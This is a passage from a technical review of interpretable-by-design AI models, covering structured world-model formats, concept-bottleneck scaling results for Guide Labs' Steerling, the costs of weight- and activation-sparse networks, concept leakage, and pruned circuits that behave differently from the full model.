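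To make the result readable, the designer fixes part of the program. A quantum-chemistry simulator *Q*, which people wrote and understand, determines how the state of the world changes:

state at time t + 1 = Q(state at time t)

predicted observation at time t = B(state at time t)

The search now chooses only the initial state and *B*, a "bridging law" that converts the state into what, say, a camera would record. *B* must be the same at every step, and no observations are fed in along the way. Because *Q* describes atoms, a diamond should appear in the state as a lattice of carbon.

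No real computer could carry out this search, but the scheme has a more basic flaw. Atoms can form a computer, so simulated atoms can too. The search could choose an initial state that contains a computer, and a *B* that reads the computer's output. That computer could run a better approximation of physics, with fine detail only where it matters, which would be more efficient than simulating every atom on the planet and probably more accurate. Anyone who inspected the state would find the parts of a computer, with the world encoded somewhere in its memory in a form as unreadable as the programs the designer had tried to avoid.

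A much simpler format can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a designer wants to predict a lamp that is bolted to the floor and blinks on and off. The state has a position *x* and a speed *v*, and the fixed rule adds *v* to *x* at each step. A search could start with *x* = 0 and *v* = 1 and find a bridging law under which the lamp is on whenever *x* is even. As *x* runs through 0, 1, 2, 3, the law correctly predicts on, off, on, off. Here *x* works as a clock, even though the state appears to describe an object moving at a steady speed.

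*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* suggests, without proof, that only a small minority of the solutions that predict well use a format as intended. Extra rules might keep computers out of the initial state, but the essay predicts that the search would still not find the intended solution.

Designers have met milder versions of the problem in practice. The 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM, a network with special memory cells, warned that early in training the network tends to "abuse" the cells, for instance by using them to supply a constant. Some restrictions do hold, as in the essay's example of the convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image and so cannot learn a separate rule for dogs on the left. This limits what the network can compute, but a person still has to find out what its units represent.

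### Guessing the structure or finding it

Wentworth's later dialogue, *Why not just train for interpretability*, argues that the world and the networks trained on it divide remarkably cleanly into natural parts, but that people have to discover those parts by looking. A designer who chooses decision trees or a sparsity penalty is guessing at the parts, like someone who draws a map of New York without having seen the city or another map. If the guess is wrong, the resulting model is a mess from which the designer can learn almost nothing about how to improve the guess.

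One of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models replied that crude guesses have already helped. Sparse autoencoders are built on little more than the assumption that few features are active at once. If progress required a nearly correct theory of the world's parts, such a weak assumption should have produced random sparse patterns, but the features seem closer to real concepts than neurons do. Also requiring connections to be sparse made circuits far simpler, which the researcher considers a second step in the right direction.

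This is a fair answer to the strongest form of Wentworth's claim, though its two pieces of evidence are not equally good. The evidence from circuit size is weaker, because Goodfire's results make the gap between neurons and dictionary features look smaller, and a smaller circuit does not by itself have more meaningful parts. The nested-list circuit is better evidence, because OpenAI used its interpretation of the circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made.

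Another reply to the dialogue describes a direct trial, in which its writer spent several months training a model of DNA to be readable. The writer hoped to find one neuron for each of two well-known patterns, both 22 letters long. Instead, the model had groups of neurons, with each neuron active at one position within a pattern. Many neurons were easy to name afterwards, but the writer could not have guessed in advance what they would represent. The most helpful tool was a table of how similar the model's activations were to one another, which requires far fewer assumptions about their structure. The writer counted this as support for Wentworth, although the training produced many readable neurons.

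### World models with recognisable parts

Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that if the world has natural parts, capable systems might come to represent them regardless of the format their designers choose. This claim applies only to a system's world model (its knowledge of how things are), not to its heuristics, which Ruthenis expects to be a jumble.

One argument is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient ways of summarising the world depend mostly on the world and little on who is summarising it. Different systems should therefore arrive at similar concepts, which people should recognise. This would answer Wentworth's objection, as a tidy format does not, by giving a reason to expect the model's variables to match things people already have words for.

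Ruthenis also argues that when two complex systems work together, they need a stable format for the information that passes between them. A planner and many smaller routines would all have to look up the concept of rain, for example, so the world model would have to store its concepts in a consistent format. A researcher who worked out that format could read the whole world model instead of decoding it one feature at a time.

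The knowledge would also have to be in one place. An AI that played chess and debated with people could keep two separate models if the activities never overlapped. But if a person argued with it during a game, the argument might distract them and their moves might reveal how they think, so the AI would do better with a single combined model.

Ruthenis admits that the evidence from language models is mixed. The ROME method can edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's output about the tower then fits that location, but the tower does not come up in conversations about Rome. Similarly, editing a fact about cheese does not change the model's output about particular cheeses. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers have failed to recognise the unified model and partly because it appears only in more capable systems. Either could be true, but both allow Ruthenis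 to keep the hypothesis despite results that seem to contradict it.

### Graphs of learned vectors

In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Eric Drexler proposes quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), a format designed to be only partly readable. A QNR is a graph whose nodes hold learned vectors and whose links show how the nodes relate. It resembles a sentence with vectors in place of words and a network of relations in place of grammar. A vector can express more than a word. For example, a vector of about a hundred numbers can specify a face more exactly than a paragraph could.

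Drexler expects AI systems to adopt such graphs because they are useful. It seems wasteful to keep detailed facts in the weights of an enormous network when the network could look them up in an external store, as some language models already did with ordinary text. A store of separate entries would also be easier to correct, since one entry could be changed without rewriting the others.

Training would shape the graphs, so nobody would assign their meanings in advance. Drexler argues that the format should still encourage the model to build large meanings from smaller, distinct ones. In the best case, a person could translate a graph into ordinary language with some loss. In the worst plausible case, a person could tell that a graph was about stars and not molecules, but not what information about stars it contained.

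Drexler offers reasons but no experiments. The sceptics' arguments apply especially to the vectors, since a node with a hundred unlabelled numbers can hold a lot of information that its position in the graph doesn't suggest. Even in the worst case, though, the structure could be useful, because someone looking for knowledge about pathogens would know which part of the store to examine.

### Variables tied to physical quantities

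A designer can make variables represent the intended quantities by measuring those quantities, even roughly. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, do this for systems that predict motion from camera images. Their model, PIWM, has to represent quantities such as position and angle, and it uses equations of motion that the researchers supply to predict how those quantities change. Training estimates unknown constants in the equations, such as mass or friction.

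The supervision is weak because the training labels are samples from a range and not exact values. The width of the range is a fraction δ of all the values the quantity can take. If a car can be anywhere along 10 metres of track and δ is 5 per cent, the range is half a metre wide, and its centre can be off by up to a quarter of a metre. A car at 4.0 metres might get a range from 3.95 to 4.45. The researchers draw 50 samples from this range, and training minimises

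(predicted position − average of the samples)²

Labels like these would penalise the false solution for the blinking lamp as soon as *x* moved away from the lamp's real position. The designer would then discover that the format had no variable for whether the lamp was on.

Mao and colleagues tested PIWM on a pole balancing on a cart, a lunar lander and a small racing car, with 60,000 recorded runs of each. In one version, a single network turns the image into physical quantities. In another, one network compresses the image and a second extracts the quantities from the compressed form. The two-stage version was the most accurate when the compressed form had to use a fixed set of 512 codes. Its error stayed low over 30 steps of prediction, while the errors of ordinary sequence models, which had no physical equations, grew quickly.

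A stricter test is whether the learned constants, such as the mass of the pole, match the real ones. A model that only correlated with the physics could predict well for a while, but it would be unlikely to recover the right mass. The learned constants were close to the real ones for the cart and the lander. The car's constants could not be checked, because their true values are unknown and the equations for the car are only approximate.

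The experiment shows that rough measurements can give variables their intended meanings when a designer already knows which quantities matter and what equations they obey. The labels were the true states with artificial noise added, an easier case than a faulty sensor whose errors follow a pattern. Most concepts in a language model have no equation of motion. For text, the nearest equivalent to these measurements is Guide Labs' machine-written labels, but those are generated by another model rather than measured.

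### Evidence that would move each side

Researchers could run Wentworth's thought experiment as a real one by taking a structured model and an ordinary network that perform equally well, removing every label, and asking people or AI agents to recover what the parts represent. If they did much better on the structured model, the structure would be supplying more than Wentworth allows. The result would persuade Byrnes only if the advantage lasted as the models grew.

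*Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, from the research group EleutherAI, tests descriptions on a harder task than sorting texts. It replaces one of a language model's MLPs with a transcoder and has another model describe each of the transcoder's neurons. A language model then predicts how active each neuron is from its description and the surrounding text, and these predictions replace the transcoder's own calculation of that activity. The less the network's final output changes, the more of the computation the descriptions have captured. Sceptics already have to explain how the Goodfire researchers could predict strong activations from descriptions. Similar results with weak activations, unfamiliar text and many neurons at once would be much harder to dismiss.

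The natural way to test Ruthenis's view is to repeat the Eiffel Tower edit in increasingly capable models. If the edit started to change what they said about Rome, this would suggest that their knowledge was coming together in one place. If even very capable models kept the two directions separate, the appeal to future systems would be hard to defend.

Researchers could test the warning about intended meanings by keeping PIWM's equations of motion, removing the position labels and training the model only to predict images. If its variables still matched real positions and angles, perhaps in different units, that would show that a well-chosen format is sometimes enough to give variables their intended meanings. If the model still predicted well but its variables no longer matched anything physical, that would be a measured case of the failure that is only hypothetical in the quantum-chemistry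 example.

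## What readable structure costs in capability

Even if named concepts or sparse circuits are meaningful, people may not want them if they make a model much worse. On tabular data, the accuracy lost by restricting a formula depended on the data set. With language models, size also matters, because a penalty that is small in a small model might grow in a large one.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of trained models, that relates loss to model size, training data or total computing power. If it holds outside the range of those models, researchers can use it to predict how well a larger model will do before they train it.

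### Guide Labs' four families

Madsen and colleagues used scaling laws to test whether their concept module makes models weaker. They trained ordinary next-token models and models that fill in blanks, as Steerling does, each with and without the module. All four families used the same data and optimizer settings.

At each of four compute budgets, they trained four to six sizes of model and gave the smaller ones more text, so that every model cost about the same. A model that is too small cannot learn enough, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses form a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point gives the best loss for that budget. The researchers then fitted the four lowest points of each family with

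best loss = a × C^α

where C is the compute and α is negative. They also estimated the limit that each family's loss would approach with unlimited size and data.

| Family | Exponent α | Fall in loss for 10 times the compute | Estimated limit (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
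| Blank-filling | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Blank-filling with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues describe the module's effect as "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". This offset is in the exponents, so even if it is fixed, the difference in loss between the concept models and the plain ones changes with compute. In the next-token families, every tenfold increase in compute would improve the concept models by 2.3 per cent relative to the plain ones, so the concept models would eventually be better if that trend continued.

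Madsen and colleagues do not claim this, because they think the small concept models are at an artificial disadvantage. The concept library is the same size for every model. Adding the module to a network of 9 million parameters brings the total to 83 million, 89 per cent of which is the module. In Steerling, the module's share is only 4 per cent, because the rest of the network grows much faster than the module. The smallest concept models therefore have unusually high losses, which makes a line starting from them steeper.

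This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence for a fixed offset. Because the disadvantage shrinks as models grow, it could mask a second penalty that grows slowly. The disadvantage also heavily distorts the fit. Taken literally, the estimated limits imply that a next-token model with unlimited resources would predict the same text far better with the module than without it, which is hard to believe.

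The intervals for these limits are wide. The intervals for the exponents are narrow, at most 0.004 either way, but each exponent is based on only four points, and the intervals do not account for errors that affect all the small models in the same direction. The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although they describe the range as three orders of magnitude. The budgets for the plain and concept families overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations.

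### Predicting Steerling's loss

Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep. To predict its loss, Madsen and colleagues used a formula that treats size and data separately:

loss = L∞ + A / P^α + B / D^β

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the limit. The other symbols are constants fitted to the small models, and α here differs from the earlier α. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61, while the simpler formula, which has no limit, predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72.

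The gap of 0.11 means Steerling gave the right tokens about 10 per cent less probability than predicted. Closing it would take about 1.8 times the compute by the simpler formula's exponent, and more if the curve flattens as the second formula implies. Some of the gap may come from a training mistake unrelated to concepts. Guide Labs blanked out too much of the text late in the main run, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before later training restored it.

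A good prediction here shows that concept models scale predictably, but the formula was fitted only to other concept models, so the prediction doesn't measure how much capability a model loses by using concepts. Measuring that loss at this size would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way without the module, and Guide Labs did not train one.

### Comparison with other models

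Guide Labs instead compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The next table shows the average over seven tests, the score on GSM8K (a school mathematics test), and the average over the other six tests.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
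| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other models average 57.8. Steerling is about 11 per cent below that, close to the 10 per cent that Madsen and colleagues report. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Its score on that test rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during the last 150 billion tokens of training, when Guide Labs added more mathematics and code.

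This is good evidence that a model with a concept module can be useful and that any loss of capability at this size is not enormous. But the models differ in data, design and compute, and any of these differences could hide a moderate loss or make one appear where none exists.

As Guide Labs' models grew, the concept module's share of the output scores rose with compute, reaching 88 per cent in Steerling, though this counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. The models therefore did not rely more on the remainder, which is another way a design could keep its capability. In smaller tests, the company traded some readability for efficiency by compressing the vectors of the unnamed concepts to about a fifteenth of their size. This did not affect capability but reduced the module's share from about 90 to 80 per cent.

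### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had a very different experience with sparse weights. They plotted each model's loss against the average size of its circuits on their 20 programming tasks. For a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the loss higher, so a designer who wants smaller circuits has to accept worse predictions.

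Widening the network without adding connections lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller, improving the whole tradeoff curve between the two. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The main obstacle is the compute that sparse models need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model of equal ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. A sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered through its matrices, so it can't make good use of the faster units. Training also has to calculate an update for every weight, including the zeros, because any of them might become useful again. Many neurons end up never activating,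 which wastes more compute.

Better software could make weight-sparse networks more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think these networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues listed both problems as unsolved. In a post about the work, Gao and colleagues set the more modest goal of a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

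These results do not show whether the penalty grows with model size. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times comes from small models. Widening those models while keeping the number of connections fixed brought an encouraging improvement, but a much more capable model would presumably need more connections.

### Trading width for sparsity

Limiting the number of active neurons seems to cost much less. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of their small story model, with seven widths and five limits on activity, one of which was no limit at all. They summarised the results as

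loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where K is the number of neurons that may be active in a layer and M sets the layer's width. Each layer has 256 × M neurons.

Suppose a designer reduces K from 64 to 8. The last factor grows by 8^0.015, or 1.032, so the loss rises by about 3 per cent. To cancel this, M has to grow by a factor of

8^(0.015 / 0.038) ≈ 2.3

A layer with 3,600 neurons, 64 of them active, should therefore predict about as well as one with 8,200 neurons, 8 of them active. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that large models could be very sparse without losing capability.

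However, the factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models. The penalty is larger relative to an ordinary dense model. The main sparse model has 8,192 neurons per layer, while a dense model needed only 1,024 to reach a similar loss. The formula gives a loss of 1.44 for that sparse model, but its actual loss was 1.466. The error is small, but more than half the size of the 3 per cent effect in the example.

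In the widest layers with eight neurons active at a time, 23 per cent of the neurons were almost never active, compared with 3.5 per cent in the main model. Extra width also requires more compute, since the layer has to calculate every neuron's activation to find the eight largest. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models already add width with little extra compute by skipping the calculations for most neurons. But those models choose whole groups of neurons, so it is not clear that the same method would work for choosing eight individual neurons.

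### Sparse features and sparse attention

Mack and colleagues tested the ParityTransformer, which passes every MLP's input through a sparse list of features, at two larger sizes. They trained it on 20 billion tokens and measured how many tokens an ordinary model of the same size needed to reach about the same loss.

| Size | Loss (sparse / dense) | Tokens for the dense model | Extra tokens | Extra time per token |
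|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 3.158 / 3.135 | 2.13 billion | 9.4 times | 1.47 times |
| 1.3 billion | 2.808 / 2.828 | 3.0 billion | 6.7 times | 1.22 times |

Multiplying the last two columns gives a total overhead of about 14 times for the smaller model and 8 times for the larger one, but two sizes are too few to establish that the overhead falls with size. The dense models had also barely started training. The larger one was trained on about 2.3 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 170 for Steerling, and the overhead might be quite different after a full training run.

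When Mack and colleagues replaced the fixed formula for feature directions with learned directions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model grew to 4.5 billion parameters and took 3.2 times as long per token as a dense model. A version with more features would have had 14.2 billion parameters, but it ran out of memory on their four-chip machine.

Draye and colleagues avoided most of the training by starting with finished models and removing attention links. They set loss limits in advance, at 3.50 for GPT-2 (originally 3.48) and 2.29 for OLMo-7B (originally 2.25). Both models stayed within 0.01 of these limits with less than half a per cent of their links. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard tests.

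An increase of 0.04 could be significant because small changes in loss can represent a lot of training, as Bushnaq argued about feature dictionaries. If OLMo followed Guide Labs' exponent for ordinary next-token models, the increase would be equivalent to losing about a quarter of its training compute, which is still far less than the other sparse designs lose. However, the texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Removing links might do more damage in long documents, where a model has to use information from thousands of tokens back.

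### Why the costs differ

These designs restrict different parts of the network and leave the model different ways around the restriction.

| Design | What it restricts | What stays unrestricted | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling | The step before the output | The transformer layers, and a remainder | 8 billion parameters |
| Sparse attention | Links between tokens | The MLPs | 7 billion parameters |
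| ParityTransformer | The input to every MLP | Attention, and the weights inside the MLPs | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Sparse Transformer | The active neurons in every MLP | Attention, and all the weights | Five narrow layers |
| Weight-sparse models | Nearly every weight | A table of common token pairs | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |

Steerling loses little capability in large part because its remainder lets the model bypass its concepts. A smaller version did clearly worse without the remainder. A ParityTransformer's MLPs have no bypass. Sparse weights limit every step of the computation, and current chips cannot take advantage of the zeros.

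The designs that lose less capability also make less of the model readable. Steerling loses little capability, but it only adds a readable last step to an opaque transformer. Its result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that making the transformer itself readable greatly reduces capability.

### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test of Guide Labs' claim would be to train Steerling again without its concept module, on the same text and with the same total compute. The original main run took 320 A100 chips about 21 days, so a second run would be expensive but feasible. The difference in loss between the two models would be the concept module's penalty at 8 billion parameters.

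To test whether the penalty grows, researchers would need several such pairs. They could start at 3 billion parameters, where the module is about 7 per cent of the model and the fixed library matters much less, and continue well past 8 billion. For each pair, they should report how much extra compute the readable model needs to match the plain one. Guide Labs would be right that the penalty is fixed if that multiple stayed constant as the models grew, and if the share of the output that comes from named concepts did too. Otherwise, a larger model might seem to need less extra compute only because less of it was readable.

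The same test would work for sparse designs, using circuit size on a fixed set of tasks to measure readability. Testing OpenAI's method this way would require models with hundreds of millions and then billions of non-zero weights. If the compute multiple stayed near 100 or fell, building a readable model at the level of GPT-3 would depend mainly on money and engineering. If it kept rising, sparse weights would be practical only for small models built for study.

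## Whether the readable part produces the behaviour

A readable structure is worth some loss of capability only if it produces the behaviour that people attribute to it. Researchers have found cases in several designs where it does not. Concept variables can carry information that their labels leave out, and an opaque network determines when those variables are active. Pruned circuits can solve a task differently from the full model, and feature dictionaries can contain directions that the network does not use.

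### How a concept variable leaks

Suppose an x-ray model must grade arthritis from 0 to 2 by counting two signs, bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Its designers labelled only the spurs. After training, the "bone spur" variable takes these values for four equally common kinds of patient.

| Bone spur | Narrowed joint | Grade | Value of "bone spur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 0.95 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.75 |
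| No | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.05 |

The variable detects spurs perfectly, because it is above 0.5 exactly when a spur is present. But it also encodes whether the joint is narrowed, so the final stage can compute the grade from this one number. A person would wrongly conclude that the grade depended only on spurs.

Corrections can also go wrong. A radiologist who confirms the second patient's spur sets the variable to 1. The final stage has learned to associate values near 0.95 with a narrowed joint, so it raises the grade from 1 to 2, even though the radiologist only confirmed what the model had already detected.

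*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines this problem using mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the true label, Ĉ the model's variable and Y the answer, the variable leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, the true label carries 0.5 bits about the grade and the variable carries 1.5, so the leak is 1 bit. A variable can also leak information about another concept. The same formula measures that leak if the other concept's label replaces Y.

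### Early experiments on leakage

Researchers first attributed leakage to joint training, which rewards concept variables for carrying any information that helps with the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs when the concept network is trained separately from the final task. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to estimate the probabilities that an image showed a 4 and that it showed a 5. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two probabilities. It reached 69 per cent accuracy, although the true labels, which were "no" for every image, would have allowed only 50 per cent.

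It could do this because a probability reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and so indicates where the image lies among all the digits. Concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues defined at random also leaked, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

In a task with three independent concepts, of which only two had labels, a model with variables for just the labelled concepts scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two true labels would have allowed only 0.875, so the variables were leaking information about the third concept. When the researchers added an unlabelled variable for the missing concept, it did not reliably learn that concept, and the labelled variables still leaked. Making the variables uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other in more complicated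 ways. Steerling's independence loss has the same limitation.

Rounding the concept probabilities to 0 or 1 works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on artificial data whose concept labels revealed nothing about the answer. A model that passed on probabilities was still highly accurate, but rounding them reduced accuracy to about 0.5, as it should. In the x-ray example, rounding gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, which hides the narrowed joint. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts can capture a good deal about the data, so rounding is not a complete remedy.

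### Newer measurements and remedies

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model less accurate. Its test ranks the concepts by how closely their true labels correlate with the answer, then predicts the answer from the least relevant concept alone, from the two least relevant, and so on. Wherever the model's variables predict the answer better than the true labels do, the test counts the difference as leakage.

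*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but are no longer related to the images, so high accuracy must come from leakage. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" design leaked strongly because its final stage uses continuous concept scores.

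Steerling also passes on continuous activations, but it multiplies each one by a fixed vector. Hidden information about gender in "sports" could therefore change how strongly "sports" promotes its tokens, but could not make it promote different tokens for men and women. Hidden information spread across many concepts is less restricted. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) argues that if a network describes an image with *d* numbers, the number of random concepts a bottleneck needs to keep the classes separable grows only in proportion to *d*. Steerling has 33,732 named concepts for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, but it uses only 32 concepts at each position, which greatly reduces how much information can leak.

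To reduce leakage, *Concept Flow Models* arranges the concepts along a tree of decisions, so that each answer depends only on the concepts on its path. With *m* decision points, it would take *m* times as many random concepts to keep the classes separable, which makes leakage harder but still possible. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises the information that concepts carry about the input while preserving what they carry about the answer. It reports much less leakage and higher accuracy across six kinds of concept model and three data sets. The x-ray example would be hard for this method because the leaked information is relevant to the answer.

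A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage about the task and between concepts for four designs, each trained once.

| Design | Leakage about the task | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

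*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* credited the energy-based design with reducing leakage. *Measuring What Matters* instead attributes the reduction to the design predicting the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A leakage test therefore needs to be paired with a test of whether the model uses its concepts at all.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is benign. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and models that block leakage lose more accuracy when concepts are missing. The paper also argues that corrections can still work if training also minimises the model's error when every concept has its true value. In the x-ray example, the final stage would then receive exactly 1 for patients both with and without a narrowed joint, so it would stop treating 1 as a sign of narrowing.

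This answers the worry about corrections well, but not the worry about explanations. On explanations, the paper argues that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. That seems too strong for a strict bottleneck with rounded concepts. Such a model may be inaccurate, but its prediction depends only on the concept values, so a person can see which values produced it.

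### What Steerling's 0.876 counts

Steerling's remainder is an open bypass, so Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the output avoids it. For a token *y*, their measure is

concept contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

with k̂ for the named concepts, û for the unnamed ones and ε for the remainder, as before. The average over held-out text was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 in the finished base model, and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions.

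The formula counts named and unnamed concepts alike, so a score of 0.876 could be 0.800 from named concepts and 0.076 from unnamed ones, or the reverse. The unnamed share is probably not trivial, because compressing only the unnamed concepts' vectors lowered a smaller model's score.

Training also raises the score in a way that has little to do with how well people understand the model. The unnamed concepts are trained to reproduce whatever the labelled ones leave over, so a network that did this perfectly would leave no remainder and score 1.

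Concepts can account for a large share of a token's score but a smaller share of the model's choice between tokens. In the earlier bread recipe, "yeast" received 2.80 from named concepts, 0.80 from an unnamed one and 0.40 from the remainder, so its concept contribution was 3.60 / 4.00, or 90 per cent. "Yeast" beat "flour" by 1 point. Named concepts contributed 1.45 to that lead, the unnamed concept 0.20 and the remainder −0.65. By the same method, concepts account for 1.65 / 2.30, or 72 per cent, of the lead.

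Named and unnamed concepts can also overlap. Madsen and colleagues track how strongly the two vary together, where a lower figure means less overlap. The figure fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the last stage of pretraining, then rose to 2.863 after the model learned to follow instructions. The instruction-following model sends more of its output through concepts, but its named concepts share more information with the unnamed ones.

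### The network before the bottleneck

Even a model with no remainder would leave much of its computation unexplained. In the recipe, the sum shows what "fermentation" added to "yeast", but not why the activation of "fermentation" was 0.5 rather than 0.1. The activation depends on the 32 ordinary transformer layers before the concept module.

Accurate concept values do not show that the readable part produces the behaviour. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* cites a 2021 finding that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying partly on features unrelated to it. For example, a model might identify a bird's species from its beak, then predict the right wing colour from the species. The explanation would then be backwards, because it presents wing colour as evidence for the species.

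Guide Labs had a related problem when it tried to control a late version of Steerling from inside the transformer. The researchers added a concept's vector to the hidden state at earlier layers and checked whether the concept became active at the bottleneck. For roughly a third of concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strong the intervention was. These failures were concentrated among rarer concepts.

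This is possible because Steerling uses separate weights to detect a concept and to express it. The vector that "fermentation" adds to the output can differ from the pattern that activates it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the absence of such interventions in training. They then trained the model to respond to them, using about 400 million tokens with concept labels for individual tokens, and its responses improved. This training linked concepts to the earlier layers, which the exact sum at the output had not done.

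### Pruned circuits that work differently from the full model

OpenAI's weight-sparse models make the layers themselves easier to trace. But pruning switches off nearly all of the model, and the remaining parts may behave differently on their own. In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested this by training weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruning them for three tasks. The models had to match "he" or "she" to a name, choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people, and end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

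OpenAI's main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

The researcher then replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense one, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the stories would have taught a model this rule. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95 per cent accurate, though it had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for real pronouns. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but the result shows that pruning can assemble a mechanism from parts that had other functions.

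Some parts also behaved differently after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned model, it spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but it still worked because its only remaining value channels were nearly inactive except on names. Another node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.

The clearest failure came from prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they matched, so it could not have been relying on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77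 reached the required accuracy, but many of the resulting circuits used only the second name and gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched.

One cause is the rescaling step before the output. Suppose the full model's final vector has a length of 10 and a component of 2 towards the right answer. Dividing by the length leaves 0.2. A pruned model's vector might have a component of only 0.5 towards the right answer, but if its length is 1, that component is still 0.5 after rescaling. The pruned model then looks more confident, although its vector contains less evidence for the answer. Fixing the rescaling at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so this does not solve the whole problem.

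These results do not show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. The researcher set switched-off nodes to zero in the replication, whereas OpenAI froze them at their average values. The researcher thinks using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. OpenAI also used its nested-list circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made, which pruning alone could not have guaranteed. The criticism applies to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

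A commenter who works on breaking networks into parameter components had seen the same problem in that work. In a large network, a search can find deletions whose effects cancel, and so produce almost any result with very few nodes left. The commenter suspected that recent circuits made of ordinary neurons might have this flaw too, but had not checked. As a remedy, the commenter suggested switching off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to make the circuit fail, because a real mechanism should work whichever of the other nodes are present. The adversary needs limits, such as having to make one choice for a whole batch of examples, or it could break a good circuit by exploiting noise.

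### Testing dictionaries against random ones

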